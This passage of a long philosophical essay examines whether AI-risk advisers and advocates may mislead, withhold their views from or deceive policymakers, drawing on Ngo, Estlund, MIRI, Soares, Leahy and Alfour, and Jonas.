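Estlund and Dahl ask what experts are entitled to do, but Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, considered what happens to experts when they try to gain control in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (July 2024). The first of his three claims is that the AI safety community is "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to do things that significantly increase its power. It raises a lot of money, seeks influence in governments and companies, and tries to control how AI systems get their values. It also favours people who share its worries for jobs and grants, tries to keep some research and models from being released, and recruits students.

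Ngo thinks these people seek more power than most advocacy groups do, because they judge actions by results, feel that the rest of the world won't act until it is too late, and focus on a small elite with similar motives. He doesn't call them selfish, and he thinks nobody can get anything done without seeking some power.

His second claim is that the world resists such attempts whatever the motive. Outsiders find it hard to judge motives, and people who want power for its own sake also produce good arguments for having it. So it makes sense to ask who would gain power, and hidden funding can only increase suspicion. Ngo's examples of resistance include attacks on billionaire philanthropy and on withholding AI models, journalism that treats AI safety as a conspiracy, and a movement for faster, open-source AI. His third claim is that the stakes will rise. As more people see that control over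 AI is a form of power, those who are extremely good at winning power struggles will join in, and plans that depend on winning will become harder to carry out.

He proposes two remedies. The first is to focus on legitimacy, by informing the public or creating mechanisms that stop power from becoming too concentrated, since people are less likely to see such work as a grab for power. The second is to focus on competence. Decision-makers will take the danger more seriously anyway as it becomes less speculative, so whether they are worried now matters less than whether they can respond sensibly to confusing and stressful events.

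Ngo later added that people who believe it is their job to "ensure" a good outcome are drawn towards controlling others, because anyone unreasonable might wreck the plan. Their attempts backfire, which worries them more, so they seek more control. He said this might be the most important point in practice. The adviser is at risk of this as soon as he decides that he must get the minister to refuse, because her tolerance of risk then becomes an obstacle to remove. Ngo would have him contribute in ways that improve the odds of a good outcome if the rest of the world cooperates.

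Commenters objected that Ngo had left out his own employer, OpenAI. One of them, who accepted that Ngo was sincere, wrote that OpenAI was seeking more power than any group of people in history and would probably benefit if the safety community had little influence. Ngo added a disclaimer saying where he worked and a note that big companies, especially those building AGI (AI as capable as people at most tasks), are also strongly power-seeking. He had left these companies out partly because people already allow for their power-seeking. Someone complained in reply that much of what he called power-seeking was an attempt to stop him and his colleagues from gaining far more power than any company ever had.

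Ngo's job is a good reason to examine his claims more closely, but they could still be true. His evidence is a bigger weakness, because he lists hostile reactions without systematically comparing the safety community with, say, the climate movement, as another commenter asked him to. Some of that hostility may also have been to the policies themselves rather than to anyone's gathering power.

In other comments, Ngo said that choosing legitimacy makes it harder to get your own ideas adopted when others disagree, and he called the hope of avoiding this trade-off by being cleverer "mostly an illusion". One person suggested that seeking influence in socially acceptable ways, such as attending networking events, provokes no resistance. Ngo agreed about a single event, but not about someone who takes every chance to pitch herself to the most powerful people she can find. Another commenter doubted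 that either remedy would help much and thought that people with a rare combination of qualities would need to be in power. Ngo replied that, from outside, this looked like a cognitive bias that led people to overrate power-seeking.

A later reviewer gave the post a score of zero for underestimating how hard it would be, at least in the United States, to keep AI safety from becoming a partisan issue once voters cared about it. If so, even patiently informing the public could divide people. Another reader proposed getting better at winning power struggles. Ngo's argument gives reasons to expect this to fail, but it could not show that success would be wrong. If an adviser were sure he would never be caught, only Estlund's argument would give him a reason to refrain.

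### Company heads whom nobody elected

Many people who make decisions about AI have a weaker claim to that authority than the minister. In a television interview reported by Fortune (2025), Anderson Cooper asked Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who had elected him and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. "No one. Honestly, no one," Amodei replied. He said he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies and a few people making these decisions, and that this was one reason he favoured regulation. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 he said the concentration of power had happened "almost overnight, almost by accident".

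Townhall's *Should Voters Get a Say on AI?* (2026) defends the arrangement. It argues that fearful voters would block most inventions, that representatives exist to filter what the public wants, and that the market is a form of democracy because customers decide which products succeed. This is a fair defence of leaving ordinary products to companies, but it works less well for a risk of catastrophe, because people who never buy the product can still die from it. Customers also can't express a view about a danger that nobody has described to them.

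Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* goes further and argues that a legitimate process would begin by deciding whether to build such systems at all. It objects that when companies consult the public, they ask how people would like the systems adjusted and remain free to ignore the answers. It also quotes Amodei as saying he would accept some kind of joint oversight by several elected governments, because one government could abuse the technology as easily as one company could.

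If company heads have no right to impose the risk, an employee who lies to one of them to stop a training run does not usurp a public authority. Kant's objection to lying still applies, but the legitimacy argument is weaker against deceiving a company head than against deceiving a minister. The employee has no right to decide either, since nobody chose him or his boss to settle a question that belongs to others. His best course is to take what he knows to someone with a stronger right to decide, such as a regulator or a legislature.

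### Governments that do not answer to their people

Dahl gave his lecture in Santiago in 1985, when Chile was under military rule. He said that authoritarian rulers were especially prone to folly, partly because their power leads the people who inform them to distort the information. An adviser who gives such a ruler false estimates therefore worsens one of the defects that make the regime dangerous.

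An undemocratic government may still have some authority. In *Democratic Equality and Political Authority*, Viehoff reports that most theorists think no existing state has authority over all its subjects on every issue, but that many states have some authority, for instance because they can coordinate people. Viehoff calls the cases where a state lacks authority "authority gaps". A dictatorship's ban on reckless training runs might bind its companies, even though the dictatorship has no right to imprison its critics.

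Elected governments also fall short of the ideal. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, reports that nearly eight in ten Americans think it urgent for the government to pursue AI regulation, but that in one survey Americans trusted independent experts more than the federal government or industry to set limits. Trusting experts more than politicians does not amount to giving them a mandate to decide, and the people surveyed presumably expected independent experts to tell them the truth.

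### People who bear the risk without a vote

Even a perfectly democratic minister answers only to her own country. Van Buuren (2025) argues in *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* that this is one reason nuclear weapons can never be fully democratic. Two common principles in political theory would give a say to everyone a decision affects (the all-affected principle) or to everyone the state coerces (the all-subjected principle). Nuclear weapons satisfy neither. A nuclear war would cause famine far from the fighting, and nuclear threats restrict what people in other countries can do, but only the voters of nine states have any chance of controlling the weapons.

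The all-affected principle applies just as well to a training run that could end in a global catastrophe. The all-subjected principle applies less clearly, because a minister who licenses such a run isn't threatening foreigners to make them obey her. Someone who accepts only the all-subjected principle could say that the minister wrongs foreigners by endangering them but doesn't owe them a vote.

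Foreigners can at least protest or press their own governments to negotiate. People who are not yet born can do neither, and no election could include them. Dahl quotes John Stuart Mill's view that people are safe from harm by others only as far as they can protect themselves, and by that standard future people are not safe at all. This is a gap in the democratic case, and the adviser may feel that he is the only person involved in the decision who is thinking of them.

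He still can't claim to represent them. They did not choose him, and they have interests on both sides, since they would inherit the benefits of AI as well as the danger. He can, however, make sure that the minister's L, the loss she weighs against the benefit, includes the people outside her electorate. She might then lower her threshold herself. A parliament could also appoint somebody to speak openly for future generations, with limits on what that person may do.

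### Telling the public as well as the minister

If the minister's right to decide comes from the public, the public needs to know enough to judge her. Van Buuren, drawing on the political theorist Josiah Ober, says that delegated power is democratic only if citizens can remove their representatives, choose between distinct candidates and have enough information to judge them. Dahl raised this worry about nuclear policy in a 1953 essay excerpted by Arms Control Wonk (2016), writing that the political processes of democracy "do not operate effectively with respect to atomic energy policy". Benedict says that citizens today need authoritative public information about nuclear weapons and the plans for using them.

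Briefing officials alone therefore satisfies the argument only in part. Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) quotes the technology critic Tristan Harris, who claims that the leaders of top AI companies will privately put the chance of human extinction at 20 per cent, and asks whether eight billion people know that. His figure is second-hand, and he does not name the leaders. But if it were even roughly right, voters who had not heard it could hardly have accepted the risk.

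This does not oblige the minister's adviser to give her briefing to a newspaper. He may have promised confidentiality, and some details could help people build weapons or attack computer systems. Even if a government owes the public an account, not every official has the right to release it. The adviser can still urge the minister to publish the estimate, the range and the reasons for the disagreement, since these would seldom help an attacker. Independent researchers have less reason to speak only to officials.

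Interfluidity's *Authority minimization* (2024) argues that experts should claim as little authority as their knowledge allows and leave the public as much room for choice as possible. On this view, the adviser could tell the minister that no well-informed colleague puts the risk below 1 per cent, which limits what she can reasonably believe, but not that "the science" requires her to refuse. An expert who follows this advice may understate what he knows, which would also leave the minister poorly informed.

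Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes separating the experts who advise from the people who decide. A council of 100 randomly selected Americans would choose three "constitutions", documents that set out how AI models should behave. Companies could win certain federal contracts only if their models followed one of the three. Council members would first have three months of briefings, and a government AI centre would assess the candidate constitutions but would not choose among them. The briefings are the weak point, because experts in government and industry would write the training materials. If they slanted the materials to secure a particular choice, the council would be deciding in name only. The proposal also leaves open whether anyone should build AI systems, since the council would choose only how they behave.

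### When an authority fails

A minister might refuse to read the evidence, take money from the company, or hide the risk from parliament. It would be dangerous for an adviser to decide that she has therefore forfeited any right to the truth, because he would be the judge of her failure and might mistake her disagreement with him for failure. Estlund's account suggests judging the procedure instead of the decision, since her authority comes from the procedure. A minister who accepts a 20 per cent risk after a fair hearing may be reckless but still has the right to decide, whereas one who sold the licence does not, even if her decision turns out to be sensible.

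An official who loses the right to decide mainly loses the claim to be obeyed. Estlund defines authority as the moral power to require or forbid actions through commands, and a bribed minister's order to issue the licence no longer binds her adviser. He may resign or refuse to carry it out. He may also have no duty to volunteer information to her if he has good reason to think she will pass it to the company or use it to do harm. A scientist under a dictatorship may not owe its rulers any briefing.

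But an official's claim not to be lied to never came from her office. Korsgaard's exceptions might remove that claim in the worst cases without making it acceptable to lie to every corrupt or lazy official. An official's failure also doesn't cancel what the adviser owes to the people she was supposed to serve. A lie told to a bribed minister can still reach parliament, which took no bribe. The adviser should tell parliament about the bribe and give his true estimate of 10.

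## How much of their view honest advocates must state

An adviser who refuses to lie still has to decide how much to say. Suppose he thinks every country should stop developing more powerful AI until somebody knows how to make it safe. A minister asks him about a bill that would make AI companies file annual safety reports, and he thinks it would help a little. If he adds that he would prefer a worldwide halt, she may decide he is a crank and stop listening to him about the bill as well.

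People who worry about misalignment risk disagree about how much of his view an advocate should tell a policymaker, even when they all reject lying. Open advocates think he should tell her all of it, including what he thinks governments should do. Moderates think he can support a bill, talk about the dangers that already worry her, and wait to bring up the halt to AI development that he favors.

### MIRI's bluntness

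The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley that spent about two decades on the technical problem of making smarter-than-human AI safe. In 2024 it put policy and communications ahead of that research and published a communications strategy. MIRI wanted to convince the major powers to shut down development of the most advanced, or "frontier", AI systems worldwide, because it believed nothing less would stop future systems from destroying humanity. It expected ordinary political bargaining to reduce any serious law to an ineffective compromise unless legislators understood the danger for themselves. In the meantime it asked governments and companies for an "off-switch", meaning the agreements, controls on computing power and procedures that would let them halt dangerous development if they later chose to.

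Several people had advised MIRI's communications manager to be more diplomatic, stay inside the Overton window (the range of ideas that people in politics treat as respectable), and avoid losing credibility by seeming weird. MIRI gave three reasons for ignoring this advice.

1. Plenty of organisations already bargain and build coalitions. Many of their staff agree with MIRI in private and water the message down in public, so somebody needs to be candid.
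2. Audiences are numb to political performance and notice when someone is manipulating them.
3. MIRI's demands are so large that only the full message could move anyone to meet them.

MIRI thought the third reason was probably the most important. It accepted that people might discount its views or stop inviting it for a while, and that it was probably making some mistakes.

These are mostly reasons to expect bluntness to work. If diplomacy worked better, they would favour diplomacy, so they don't show that the adviser has a duty to tell the minister what he thinks about a worldwide halt. Someone could even choose bluntness purely for its effect, and that would be steering even if every sentence were sincere.

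MIRI's rule about arguments is a firmer commitment. MIRI looked for writers who "know how to restrict themselves to valid arguments", and it wanted technical audiences to hold it to a high standard. In *Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)*, one of its writers worries that readers who aren't used to these rules will mistake engaging prose for salesmanship and look for hidden motives. The same writer says that MIRI is "barely in the persuasion business at all". That is hard to accept, because MIRI is trying to convince the major powers to shut down an industry.

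The rule keeps out bad arguments, but it doesn't require anyone to present the good arguments on the other side. MIRI's strategy treats it as a "central truth" that building misaligned smarter-than-human systems will kill everyone. A minister who heard only this would know what MIRI believes but could still have a poor idea of what well-informed people in general believe. Stating one's own view in full therefore doesn't replace reporting the range from 1 to 50 per cent.

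### Soares on courage

In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025), MIRI's president, similarly urged everyone who works on AI policy to say what they actually believe, loudly and often. By courage he meant naming the real problem in plain language, not being rude. A courageous speaker can tell a senator that he needn't agree, offer to explain the reasons whenever he likes, and work with him in the meantime where their interests overlap. Soares's examples of cowardice include talking about terrorists with bioweapons when you are worried about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything), and asking people to care about a tiny chance of disaster when you think the chance is large.

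What counts as courage therefore depends on the speaker's beliefs. In one of his model sentences, Soares tells the listener that AI is "your most likely cause of death". An adviser who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent probably couldn't say that honestly. Under the essay, a commenter who liked the advice but didn't share Soares's pessimism suggested that such a person could instead say that there is a real threat and society should do more about it. The commenter also wasn't convinced that people should always raise their concerns, and took the advice to be about how to raise them.

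Soares's evidence comes partly from a dinner with an elected official. He encouraged the other guests to speak their minds, but the boldest concern they raised was that future AIs might help Iranians with nuclear material. The official replied that his own worries were much bigger, that superintelligence might wipe people out, and that this could start in as little as three years. The guests had avoided raising a danger that already worried him. But an official who accepts such an invitation may be more worried than most of his colleagues. Soares could not share all the details of dinners like this one, so readers can't tell how many went badly.

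The rest of the evidence is the reception of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. Before it came out, they asked many people to endorse it.

| Whom they approached | What happened |
|---|---|
| Famous strangers | Few replied |
| Media personalities | Some said they don't endorse books, and many of those offered an interview |
| People who work in AI | Most declined to comment |
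| Elected officials | Most declined to comment, though some praised the book privately |
| Seven national security professionals | Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement, one had no time |
| Prominent people whom they could reach through a slight personal connection | Almost all took it seriously, and most endorsed it |

Soares openly acknowledges how filtered this evidence is. The table shows that strangers mostly ignored the request while friends of friends mostly granted it, so some of the praise may have been courtesy towards the friend. Praising a book is also a smaller step than backing a worldwide halt. The results are still good evidence that respectable people can hear the blunt message without being put off. They are weak evidence that it works better than a gentler one, because nobody sent the same people a milder book for comparison.

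The officials' response matters most to the adviser, but it is ambiguous. None of the members of Congress who praised the book privately would endorse it in public. Soares concludes that more people need to speak up, but a moderate could conclude that being seen to agree with him harms politicians.

### Shlegeris's doubts

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, agreed in the comments that speakers shouldn't seem ashamed of their views. But he disagreed with presenting a view as obvious when the audience doesn't find it obvious. He thought this made listeners wonder whether the speaker is an ideologue or thinks they are idiots, and made them feel less free to say they aren't convinced. He would state his concerns plainly and signal which might be surprising. Soares replied that he didn't want anyone to pretend to find something obvious.

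This is partly a question of manners, but it also bears on honesty, because a minister who relies on a speaker's confidence may believe in a consensus that doesn't exist. Soares wrote in the same discussion that hardly anyone who has studied the issues thinks the danger is really small, and another commenter answered that some educated sceptics put it at 1 per cent or less.

Shlegeris also doubted that lack of courage was a common problem among the people he knew who talked to officials. He thought the dinner story was evidence about which worries officials will listen to, but not much evidence about how to voice them. He called the thesis obviously false if it meant that you should always pitch an issue to politicians exactly as you see it, though he said that might be good advice for many people he and Soares knew. He thought Washington had become more receptive almost entirely because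 AI had become more capable. Soares answered that congressional staff had received him well as early as the summer of 2023, and that blunt people had helped cause the change by taking their arguments to Congress. AI kept improving throughout, so it is very hard to say how much of the change they caused.

### Leahy and Alfour's charge

Soares recommends candour mostly because he thinks it works. Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour said in a 2023 post that people should be honest even if they think honesty makes catastrophe more likely. They said that too many of the AI safety researchers, investors and politicians they had talked to about a moratorium thought stopping would be great but infeasible, and so chose to advocate something feasible. These people also thought that extreme views would damage their credibility, so they would be tactical about what they said without telling outright lies.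 Leahy and Alfour said that hiding your beliefs in a way that predictably leads people to believe something false is lying, whatever your intentions and however it feels.

Their best argument is that when many people do this at once, they mislead politicians, who judge what experts think partly by what experts say in public. Suppose 60 of 100 experts privately favour a halt but only 10 say so. A minister who counts public statements will conclude that a halt is a fringe idea, and will treat the next person who proposes it as fringe too. Each of the 50 who stay quiet has done little, but together they have badly misinformed her and made it harder for anyone else to speak. Leahy and Alfour reported that people had told them many times that they were a minority voice. They replied "YOU ARE the Overton window" to those who said they were stuck in it.

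If they are right, candour should become less risky as more people try it. Something like this may have happened in 2026. In *AI #189*, an issue of his AI newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz describes a "preference cascade", in which people voice concerns they had kept to themselves because others have started doing so. He also reports that opponents responded with personal attacks on anyone associated with AI safety, so speaking up was still risky.

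A commenter objected to the word "lie" and, according to another commenter, received by far the most votes. He said that people don't normally call it lying when someone merely hides a belief, and that Leahy and Alfour had defined a loaded word to put their opponents on the defensive. He is right about the word, and "mislead" would have been better. But the charge still stands if Jennifer Saul is right that misleading is generally no better than lying.

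The important word in their definition is "predictably". The adviser who supports the reporting bill without mentioning a halt misleads the minister only if she will take his support to mean that the bill would satisfy him. She won't take it that way if she knows he always wants more than he asks for.

### Asking for fifteen dollars

The same commenter offered the analogy of someone who wants a minimum wage of 20 dollars an hour but campaigns for 15 because it is more feasible. He said this isn't remotely dishonest unless the campaigner is dishonest elsewhere about wanting 20.

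The analogy works because a request is different from an assertion. People who ask for 15 dollars claim that 15 would be better than the present wage, and nobody in politics assumes that they would refuse 20. If the campaigner said that no worker needs more than 15, his lower demand would no longer be honest, because he doesn't believe that.

A $15 wage gives workers a good part of what a $20 wage would, but annual safety reports may give people almost none of the protection of a worldwide halt on AI if MIRI is right that only a halt can prevent extinction. A moderate who agrees with MIRI about this, but presents the reports as an answer to the danger, misleads the minister about what her bill can do. A moderate who thinks reports would reduce the risk by a tenth can honestly recommend them, as long as he doesn't let her think they would remove the rest.

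A worried person's full view is also often less simple than Leahy and Alfour assume. For one participant in the discussion of Soares's essay, who takes the 25 per cent view rather than the 90 per cent one, stating his full view meant being less blunt. He explained that he couldn't honestly announce that the race to build superintelligence should just stop, because he thought a coalition to stop it could make the world much worse in many scenarios. He compared the slogan to that of leftists in Iran who argued that the Shah's regime should end without asking what would replace it.

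Another commenter replied that people with this worry often tell outsiders that stopping is naive and that they prefer to continue with safeguards, but leave out that they would stop if it could be done well. An item in *AI #195*, a later issue of Mowshowitz's newsletter, sensibly suggests asking first whether you would ideally want to pause, and then how to do it. The adviser can answer yes to the first question and admit he doesn't know the answer to the second.

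### Why moderates leave things out

The simplest reason for leaving out the halt is that ministers are busy. In a twenty-minute meeting the adviser can't tell the minister everything, and discussing the halt may use up the time he needs for the bill. Limited time is a reason to be selective, but it doesn't settle what he should leave out, and he can mention a halt in one sentence. *The current bottleneck is political will*, a forum post, covers what to tell policymakers about AI in only five paragraphs, and starts with the claim that superintelligence is a very real possibility. Soares likewise complains that talking only about bioweapons uses up the meeting on something other than the main problem.

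Moderates also fear that people will dismiss them. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht argues that the field has two valuable assets, its experts' credibility and a public that already favours regulation. He says public opposition helped convince 99 senators to strike down a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws because the senators believed it was genuine. In his view, they would take it less seriously if they learned that safety organisations had cultivated it. Because few people know the arguments about AI safety well, he thinks the public would also judge careful experts by the most excitable protesters. Leicht accepts research suggesting that radicals can help moderates, but only where the public can tell the two apart, and he doubts it could if the same funders supported both.

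He also objects to campaigning on a complete programme because programmes go out of date. A movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4, the leading model of early 2023, would by now be demanding something unworkable. An expert can revise his advice in the next memo, but members of a movement may treat a revised demand as a betrayal.

Leicht argues mainly against mass movements, and advisers could accept all of his argument and still tell the minister privately of their own support for a halt. Leicht's alternative, narrow groups that campaign on issues such as young people's safety, jobs or artists' copyright, raises a harder question. Such groups can be entirely sincere, but he likes them partly because people would not identify them as mainly concerned with AI safety, and he says they could still provide "cloud cover" for policy fights. A group does not wrong its members if they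 want what it asks for, but they would have a grievance if a funder had picked their issue as a cover for something else.

The third consideration is that people can form a coalition to support the same measure for different reasons, and most laws depend on their doing so. One forum commenter wrote in 2026 that he thinks the risk of extinction is massively overblown and would never join a movement solely about it, but would join one about the harms AI is already causing. An adviser who wants companies to report serious incidents can work with him without persuading him that the extinction risk is serious.

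He was responding to a technology founder, new to AI safety, who had argued against opening with extinction when speaking to the public. The founder cited a British trial in which extinction moved people to act less than any other harm. The founder would begin with reports about local data centres, or about children who confide in AI companions, because these concern things people can see and fight, and expects people's interest to broaden from there. After the death of Molly Russell, a British teenager, public anger about harmful posts on Instagram contributed to the Online Safety Act, which covers far more than her case. Similarly, rules on testing, incident reporting and independent oversight could protect children now and help govern the most advanced systems. The founder admits that nobody has shown that a narrow concern about AI will grow that far.

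As the founder acknowledges, this argument is about which harms get people to act, not which are worst. In making it, the founder doesn't recommend hiding anything from legislators. Whether it is honest in practice depends on whether campaigners mean what they say. A campaigner who cares about what a data centre does to its neighbours' water supply can honestly campaign on that and mention superintelligence later. But if he thinks the water issue is trivial and raises it only because it draws people to meetings, he is misleading the neighbours about what he believes and what is worth their time.

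MIRI now does some of this itself. Its new daily news service covers jobs, robots and privacy as well as extinction. MIRI says publicly, in *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026), that it hopes this will make readers who don't know about the larger danger more willing to hear about it. It describes the coverage as its writers' honest opinions. So MIRI agrees with the moderates that advocates may begin with a concern the reader shares, but it rejects leaving out the larger danger.

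### The California bill

SB 1047 was a California bill that, in Soares's summary, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. While friends of his were helping draft it, he advised them to be much more explicit about the threat of extinction and to give the bill stronger powers. The legislature weakened the bill and passed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

One of the drafters took this as proof that Soares's advice had been completely wrong, because the bill was only slightly too controversial and a milder one might have become law. Soares thought the bill had failed to communicate the danger. Senator Ted Cruz said that regulation would put America behind China, and J.D. Vance said it would protect established technology companies from new competitors. Soares took these remarks as signs that politicians saw an attempt to regulate a normal young industry.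 He was not surprised, since people who really expected everyone to die would hardly ask for annual reports, and listeners notice such inconsistencies.

Both explanations predict a veto, so the veto isn't evidence for one over the other, as Soares acknowledges. The politicians might have said the same things about a blunter bill, so their remarks don't help his case much either. Vance later read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progress runs out of control, and an interviewer asked him whether the government could pause if that seemed to be happening. He said he didn't know, because China might not pause. Soares was encouraged that Vance was discussing the real issue, but Vance still worried about China after reading a very blunt account of the danger.

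Shlegeris thought a more restrictive bill would have been easier to attack and less likely to pass. He couldn't see who would have switched to supporting it, since the companies and investors who had lobbied against the bill surely wouldn't have. Soares replied that he had wanted a different kind of bill, one that addressed the danger directly and cited the scientists and industry leaders who had described it. He recalled telling the drafters that such a bill would be less likely to pass but better for the public conversation, though he acknowledged that hindsight might be affecting his memory.

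If Shlegeris remembers correctly, much of the dispute is about what a bill is for. He believed that SB 1047 would have reduced the risk of an AI takeover, though it fell far short of what he would want. Soares thought the bill did harm merely by being the safety community's public request, because it implied that annual paperwork could deal with the problem fairly well.

Later events gave some support to each side. In 2025 California enacted a milder law, SB 53, which requires the leading developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. The drafter's explanation would predict this, although AI had also become more capable and prominent by then. The drafter also admitted that the endorsements for Soares's book were "slightly breaking" his idea of what people in Washington would accept. He still wasn't sure that a bolder bill would have done better,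 since candour that works in 2025 might not have worked in 2023.

Sanders and Casar have now proposed a federal bill of the kind Soares wanted. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence, and would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has rules in place. Legislators could not mistake this for a reporting requirement. The bill shows that a senator can now make the full demand in public, but only a vote would show whether doing so helps.

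### The middle ground of 2023

A responsible scaling policy is an AI company's promise to test its models for dangerous capabilities and to add safeguards, or stop, if the tests find them. In 2023 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluations team later became METR, proposed such policies as a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing.

Leahy and Alfour wrote their post partly in response. They said many people in AI safety loudly endorsed the policies while privately believing that, in a saner world, all progress towards AGI would stop at once. They complained that Dario Amodei had used Anthropic's policy to make a moratorium look like the most extreme version of an extreme position, and that AI developers then used this framing against them in meetings. They accused Paul Christiano, the researcher who founded ARC, of "the loudest silence".

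A person who wants a moratorium but calls a scaling policy the middle ground goes further than the wage campaigner, whose request for 15 dollars leaves open what else he wants. Calling the policy the middle ground places the moratorium at one end of the range, and listeners will naturally assume that someone who recommends the middle thinks the ends are mistaken. He could have foreseen that they would get his view wrong, so Leahy and Alfour's charge is strong on this point.

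It is less certain whether anyone did this. Their account is one-sided and rests largely on private conversations with people they don't name. They don't show that Christiano or his colleagues held the view they were supposedly hiding. Someone could sincerely have thought that a pause triggered by dangerous test results was wiser than an immediate one, for instance because the models of 2023 were not yet dangerous enough to justify pausing. Such a person could accurately call their position a "middle ground". The wage commenter adds that a person may think a perfect society would pause and also think that scaling policies are good and make more sense to advocate in the actual one. These views are consistent, but listeners won't know about the first unless the person states it.

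Leahy and Alfour proposed an easy remedy: anyone who believes that progress should stop can say so publicly in writing. It is fair to ask this of people who hold that belief, but people who stay silent don't necessarily hold it.

Several parties to this dispute have since said more. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote, in a passage MIRI reproduces, that the world would benefit from being able to slow or pause frontier development. Amodei has published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that it lists five things AI legislation should include. Christiano warned on a podcast that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continue. We can't infer from these statements what anyone privately thought in 2023, because AI has changed so much since then that they all had good reason to change their minds.

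### What MIRI and ControlAI ask for now

MIRI still says on its website that its priority is to inform the world about the situation and what needs to be done, and that the only reasonable response is to stop AI development altogether until researchers have solved the alignment problem. In an appeal for donations, MIRI (2025) described its goal more gently, as helping humanity make "smart and sober decisions" about smarter-than-human AI. In October 2026 Soares called on governments to halt the training of general-purpose systems and put the chance of extinction within a decade above 50 per cent, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity* (2026).

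ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns in several countries, is equally direct. Its *The Direct Institutional Plan* proposes first designing policies against the development of superintelligence, then informing everyone relevant in the democratic process and convincing them to take a stance. In *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, Andrea Miotti (2026) says its staff tell lawmakers about the danger "without mincing words" and then ask them to act, and reports that they had briefed 279 lawmakers by March 2026. Leahy now directs its American work, which ControlAI describes as informing members of Congress about the risk of extinction and the need to prohibit superintelligence globally.

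Both organisations use "inform" for a message that includes a conclusion. This is open advocacy, and a legislator can allow for it because the conclusion is on the front page. She would have more reason to complain if an organisation with the same aim called itself a neutral source of briefings.

The moderates' case for waiting has also weakened over time. In a recent update, MIRI refers to calls by the heads of AI companies and more than a thousand employees for a possible slowdown of the industry. A minister who has read about those calls is less likely than a minister in 2023 to think an adviser who mentions a halt is irrational.

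### Two questions for the adviser

The dispute suggests that an advocate can test a decision to leave something out by asking whether the minister would feel misled if she later learned his full view, and whether he would tell her that view if she asked today.

The wage campaigner passes both questions, because politicians won't be surprised or annoyed to discover that he wants 20 dollars, and he tells anyone who asks. Someone who calls a scaling policy the middle ground while privately wanting a moratorium fails the first question, even if he would have admitted it when asked. The guests at Soares's dinner probably pass the first, because an official would have been relieved to learn that they shared his fears. Whether they pass the second depends on what they would have said if he had asked.

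The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a closer case. In Exame's *Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes* (2026), Soares asks people to read it like a warning that everyone will die if the bus goes over the cliff. He grants that there might be a tree on the way down, but says sensible people stop the bus before they argue about the odds. A reader who took the title as a statement of certainty might feel slightly misled on learning that Soares allows for some chance of survival. But he explains the title readily when asked, and people expect less precision from a title than from a briefing.

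It is better to ask whether an adviser left a minister with a false impression that a reasonable person in her position would have relied on when deciding than to depend on her questions or her feelings. A minister who suspects nothing won't ask, a cynical one may never feel misled by anyone, and a touchy one may resent every omission. The public can't question a campaigner the way a minister can, so a campaign that opens with jobs or children should at least state its other aims where anyone who looks will find them.

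The adviser needs about two sentences to pass. He can say that he supports the reporting bill, that he would go much further and try to stop the race altogether, and that he'll explain why whenever she likes. If she has no time today, he can go back to the safety reports.

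## The argument that stakes this large justify deception

Moderates and open advocates disagree about how much an adviser must say, but both would forbid him to tell a minister that the risk is 40 percent when he thinks it is 10. Someone who takes the danger seriously may object that nearly everyone, though not Kant, would lie to a murderer to save one life. With about eight billion people alive, a lie that lowered the chance of human extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million lives in expectation, not counting anyone born later. The adviser would only have to give the minister one false number, and the minister might never find out.

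Philosophers have defended parts of this argument for more than a century, usually with other dangers in mind.

### Jonas on fear and the good lie

Hans Jonas wrote *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) about technology's power to ruin the earth or disfigure human nature. Earlier ethics had no rule against ending humanity because nobody was able to do it. Jonas proposed a rule that forbids staking the existence or the essence of humanity on the outcome of an action. *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'* (Dinneen, 2014) reports that scholars generally see the book as the foundation of the precautionary principle, under which people should guard against grave harms before anyone has proved that they will happen.

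Jonas recommended a "heuristics of fear", a way of using fear to discover what is worth protecting. He thought people recognise what they don't want sooner than what they want, so picturing the loss of humanity shows them what they value in it. People don't automatically fear for those not yet born the way they fear their own violent death, so Jonas thought they have a duty to imagine the disaster and to let the thought of it move them. Because forecasts are unreliable and the stakes are so high, he would give predictions of doom priority over predictions of bliss.

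An adviser can follow all of this without lying. Jonas's rule is about how to act on uncertain forecasts, so it applies to the minister's threshold of 30 per cent, not to the adviser's estimate. If nobody may gamble with humanity's existence, a 10 per cent risk is far too high, and he can tell her so. In *La sabiduría del temor*, Coronel Tarancón (2023) makes accuracy a condition of the method. On this reading, people will tolerate the authority that prevention requires only if they have a scientifically realistic picture of the catastrophe, and a warning that sounds paranoid weakens the authority of the science behind it.

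In the book's political chapters, Jonas doubted that comfortable people would give up their excesses for the sake of future generations or poorer nations. He considered whether a well-informed and well-meaning tyranny might do better, and whether politics would need a new Machiavelli, who would have to teach in secret. Rulers might have to play "the dangerous game of mass deception" and hide the fear behind a story of hope. If the truth is too hard to bear, he wrote, the good lie must serve. But on the same page he wondered whether this underestimates people. "Perhaps the grim truth can also inspire," he wrote, calling that the better hope.

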